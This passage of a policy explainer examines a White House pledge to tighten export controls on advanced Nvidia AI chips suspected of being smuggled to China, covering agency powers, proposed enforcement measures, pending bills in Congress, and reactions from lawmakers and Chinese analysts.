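Jalonick and Williams do not report that Hassett named anyone to determine whether the chips had reached China. The Justice Department is leading the criminal investigation of Megaspeed, BIS can investigate violations of its own rules, and the intelligence agencies may have information that neither can use in court. Prosecutors must prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt, but BIS needs only a preponderance of the evidence to impose a civil penalty, and the End-User Review Committee can put a company on the Entity List because of a risk.

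The choice of standard matters because the evidence is uneven. The Texas guilty plea is strong evidence of smuggling, but it concerned H100s and H200s, not the latest chips Hassett spoke of. The Shanghai rack is recent enough, but no independent inspector is known to have seen it there. The administration could therefore accept that smugglers had sent Nvidia chips to China and still say Hassett's condition remained unproven.

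A week before Hassett's interview, Bessent had already gone further, assuming that Nvidia chips had reached China and asking how. Jim Himes, the Connecticut Democrat who will chair the House Intelligence Committee from January, was more cautious. He had been receiving intelligence briefings, but told CNN that "we do not have all the facts" about Huang's relationship with Alice Huang.

If the Commerce Department made the finding, it would be judging a problem that critics accuse it of neglecting. *Bessent on AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) also relays a New York Times report linking Lutnick's family firm to a Malaysian data centre that may serve Tencent. The link is a reason to have another department check the evidence, though it does not show that Lutnick shaped policy to help the firm.

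### Can Hassett bind BIS?

Hassett cannot give BIS orders. President Bill Clinton created the National Economic Council, which Hassett directs, by executive order in 1993 to coordinate economic policy and advise the president. The Export Control Reform Act gives the president and the commerce secretary power over exports. To carry out his pledge, Hassett would have to persuade Trump or Lutnick, and BIS would then have to issue a rule or change how it reviews licences.

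The remote access rule shows that White House staff can tighten export controls, since BIS credited the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. BIS did not mention Hassett's council, which is a separate body.

The administration had made similar general promises before. In July, Trump's nominee to oversee export controls on sensitive technologies pledged to stop America's most advanced technologies from aiding its adversaries' militaries, according to IANS's *Trump nominee vows tougher AI export controls* (2026). Hassett was more specific about what would trigger action, but a criminal investigation could take years to produce the proof. BIS does not have to wait for that proof, because the law lets it tighten controls to prevent diversion. It issued the remote-access rule without first establishing what Megaspeed had done.

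### Hassett and Bessent

Nine days before the pledge, Bessent had told CNBC that the proper chip restrictions were in place. PBS News understood him to mean the older Nvidia chips that companies openly export to China under licence. Hassett was talking about the most advanced chips, which could have reached China only improperly or through data centres abroad. Someone could therefore consistently believe that the H200 policy needs no change and that the government should do more to stop people smuggling Blackwell chips.

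Hassett and Bessent may also have been describing the same remedy in different words. Bessent had said of the chip restrictions, "We just need them enforced", in remarks that Stanciuc reported on November 16. Hassett agreed with him if "tightened up" meant more inspections and prosecutions. But if Hassett meant new licence requirements, he was admitting that the existing ones, which Bessent had just called proper, might be inadequate.

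Bessent's and Hassett's statements on remote access are harder to reconcile. Bessent said BIS had "curtailed" it, but Hassett still listed data centres among the ways chips might have reached the wrong hands. He may have meant rentals before the BIS rule, or existing services, which can continue without a licence until February.

Hassett had defended chip sales to China in the summer of 2025, when the administration was preparing to let Nvidia resume shipments of the H20, a weaker chip designed for that market. He told Fox News that if China did not buy American chips, it would be "innovating, making their own chips" and might jump ahead. Reuters' *US allowed Nvidia chip shipments to China to go forward, Hassett says* notes that the H20 was then the best chip Nvidia could legally offer in China.

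Hassett's position is consistent if he distinguishes older chips from the newest ones. But his 2025 argument also applies to smuggled chips, because a Chinese company that loses its supply of Blackwell chips has one more reason to buy from Huawei. To support tighter controls, he has to believe that for the best chips, the harm from China using them outweighs the harm from encouraging its own industry. That is a reasonable view, but he did not say how advanced a chip must be for it to apply.

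### Ways to tighten the controls

Location checks can help prove where a chip is by timing its replies to computers at known places. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies to a computer in Singapore within two milliseconds must be within about 300 kilometres of it. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would need at least 25 milliseconds. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, which makes it difficult for another machine to reply in its place.

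A slow reply proves much less, because the network may be congested. A smuggler can also disconnect the chip, since training a model does not require an internet connection. BIS would have to treat prolonged silence as a reason to investigate. If someone extracted the key, a small device in Johor could reply in place of a chip in Shanghai. A working check would also not stop remote access, because someone in Beijing could use a chip that never left Johor.

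Buyers may also object to location checks. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged security risks in the H20, after American lawmakers called for tracking features in advanced chips. Nvidia has opposed mandatory "kill switches" that would let someone disable a chip remotely. A location check can work without a kill switch, but customers would have to trust that their chips didn't contain one.

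BIS could require sellers to investigate a buyer's owners, finances and premises before shipping. A seller could also ask to see the buyer's contract with its power company, to check that the buyer has enough electricity to run the chips. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips draws more than 100 kilowatts, so a company that orders 100 racks needs at least 10 megawatts. Nvidia approved Megaspeed within four days of the company's creation, which left little time for such checks.

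A House member wants the government to enforce a Biden-era rule on chipmakers' checks of their customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*. Customer checks are weak because an honest buyer can resell to a dishonest one, and a supplier may not know that a competitor has turned a customer away. Megaspeed imported $787 million of Nvidia chips after Nvidia stopped selling to it, so requiring suppliers to report refused customers to BIS might help more than a longer questionnaire.

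A site inspector can compare the serial numbers in a data centre with the seller's records. This is the most direct way to find missing chips, but it shows only what is there on the day of the visit, so an owner with advance notice could borrow equipment to fill the gaps. American officials also need the host government's permission to inspect. In 2022, BIS adopted a policy of restricting companies in countries whose governments keep blocking its checks. The policy gives those governments a reason to cooperate, but it does not locate missing chips.

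Adding more companies to the Entity List would quickly cut them off from their suppliers without requiring criminal convictions, but their owners could register new companies under other names. BIS's suspended rule on affiliates would make this harder by automatically covering companies at least half owned by listed ones. Restoring the rule before January 10 would violate the trade truce, so the administration would have to decide whether keeping its pledge was worth a dispute with Beijing.

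All of these measures depend on enforcement staff. In 2025 BIS had one export control officer for all of South-east Asia and Australia. More officers could make more visits and follow up suspicious orders, but training them takes time, and they can do little if their superiors hold back cases for diplomatic reasons. The delay in blacklisting Megaspeed was at least partly a failure of decision-making, which extra inspectors would not have solved.

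### Which measures need Congress?

BIS can already add companies to the Entity List, inspect foreign sites and demand better customer checks. It could also make location checks a condition of the licences it grants. It would need money from Congress to hire many more staff. Several bills would make stricter controls harder for a president to abandon.

Of all the bills, the Chip Security Act comes closest to addressing the problem Hassett described. As introduced in 2025, it would require controlled chips to have a location check within 180 days of enactment, and exporters would have to tell BIS if they learned that chips had been diverted. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended exploring location checks but did not support requiring them by law.

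The AI Overwatch Act deals mainly with licensed sales. It would give congressional committees 30 days to review certain chip exports to China and other adversaries, and a chance to block them, much as Congress can review arms sales. David Sacks, then a White House adviser, opposed the bill, which is now part of negotiations over the annual defence package. The House has passed the Remote Access Security Act, but that bill became less urgent for the administration in November, when BIS used its existing powers to restrict some rentals.

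Neither Jalonick nor Williams reports Hassett endorsing a bill. The current Congress ends on January 3, and any bill that has not become law by then must be reintroduced. The defence package is probably the best remaining chance this year, because Congress passes one almost every December.

### Reactions to the pledge

Members of Congress were calling for tighter controls before Hassett spoke. In July, Elizabeth Warren had used a statutory power to demand information about what she called the administration's failure to enforce the chip controls, according to *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026), a release from the Senate Banking Committee's Democratic minority. House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, supported restricting chip shipments to China, according to EconoTimes' *Johnson Backs U.S. Curbs on Chip Sales to China Amid AI Rivalry* (2026), citing CBS News. EconoTimes' *US lawmaker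 seeks tighter chip export controls over Nvidia concerns* (2026) reports that Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, wanted Congress to act before the end of the year.

On the day of Hassett's interview, Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican and former chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, told ABC that he expected bipartisan support for chip legislation in the next Congress, according to *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026). McCaul is leaving Congress in January, so he won't vote on it himself. But Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* also describes growing Republican interest in a bill, and Democrats will control the next Congress. Trump could still veto a bill, so the number of Republicans who support it will matter.

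Nvidia did not immediately respond when the Associated Press (AP) asked about Hassett's remarks. Nine days earlier, the company had told the AP that its "limited shipments" of H200s to China were legal and authorised. It was responding to criticism of the licensed sales and did not address whether others had diverted more advanced chips.

Chinese analysts thought further restrictions would hurt China in some areas and help its chipmakers in others. In Tao's article in Global Times, a newspaper controlled by the Communist Party, the telecoms expert Xiang Ligang conceded that the gap between the best Chinese and American AI models "could persist for quite some time" because large training clusters are so expensive. He also named the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, as a remaining bottleneck. He expected China to compete by making practical AI models cheap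 and widely available.

Another analyst, Ma Jihua, was more concerned with the halt in H200 shipments. He said that companies that had planned to run finished models on those chips would have to change their plans, and that a long halt could speed up the move to Chinese chips. Chen Jing of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute had previously argued that processors from Huawei and Cambricon could already handle much of this work.

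Their comments support Hassett's 2025 warning that restrictions encourage Chinese chipmakers, although a party newspaper has an interest in presenting American controls as futile. That interest makes Xiang's admission about the gap more telling. The admission suggests that tighter controls on the newest chips could slow the training of advanced models, even if Chinese suppliers can replace the H200 for everyday use.

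### What had happened by December 6

A week after the interview, the administration had apparently announced no new rule, formal finding or timetable to carry out either commitment. The remote-access rule and the blacklisting of Megaspeed came before the pledge, so neither resulted from it. Gigabyte's account of the Shanghai rack and Huang's Senate testimony had strengthened the evidence since the interview.

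Members of both parties were dissatisfied with Huang's explanations, and a classified session was due on December 10, according to the CBS broadcast reproduced in *Face The Nation 12-06-2026* (Christopher, 2026). If officials confirmed at that session that advanced chips had reached China, lawmakers could press Hassett to keep his promise but might not be allowed to tell the public why.
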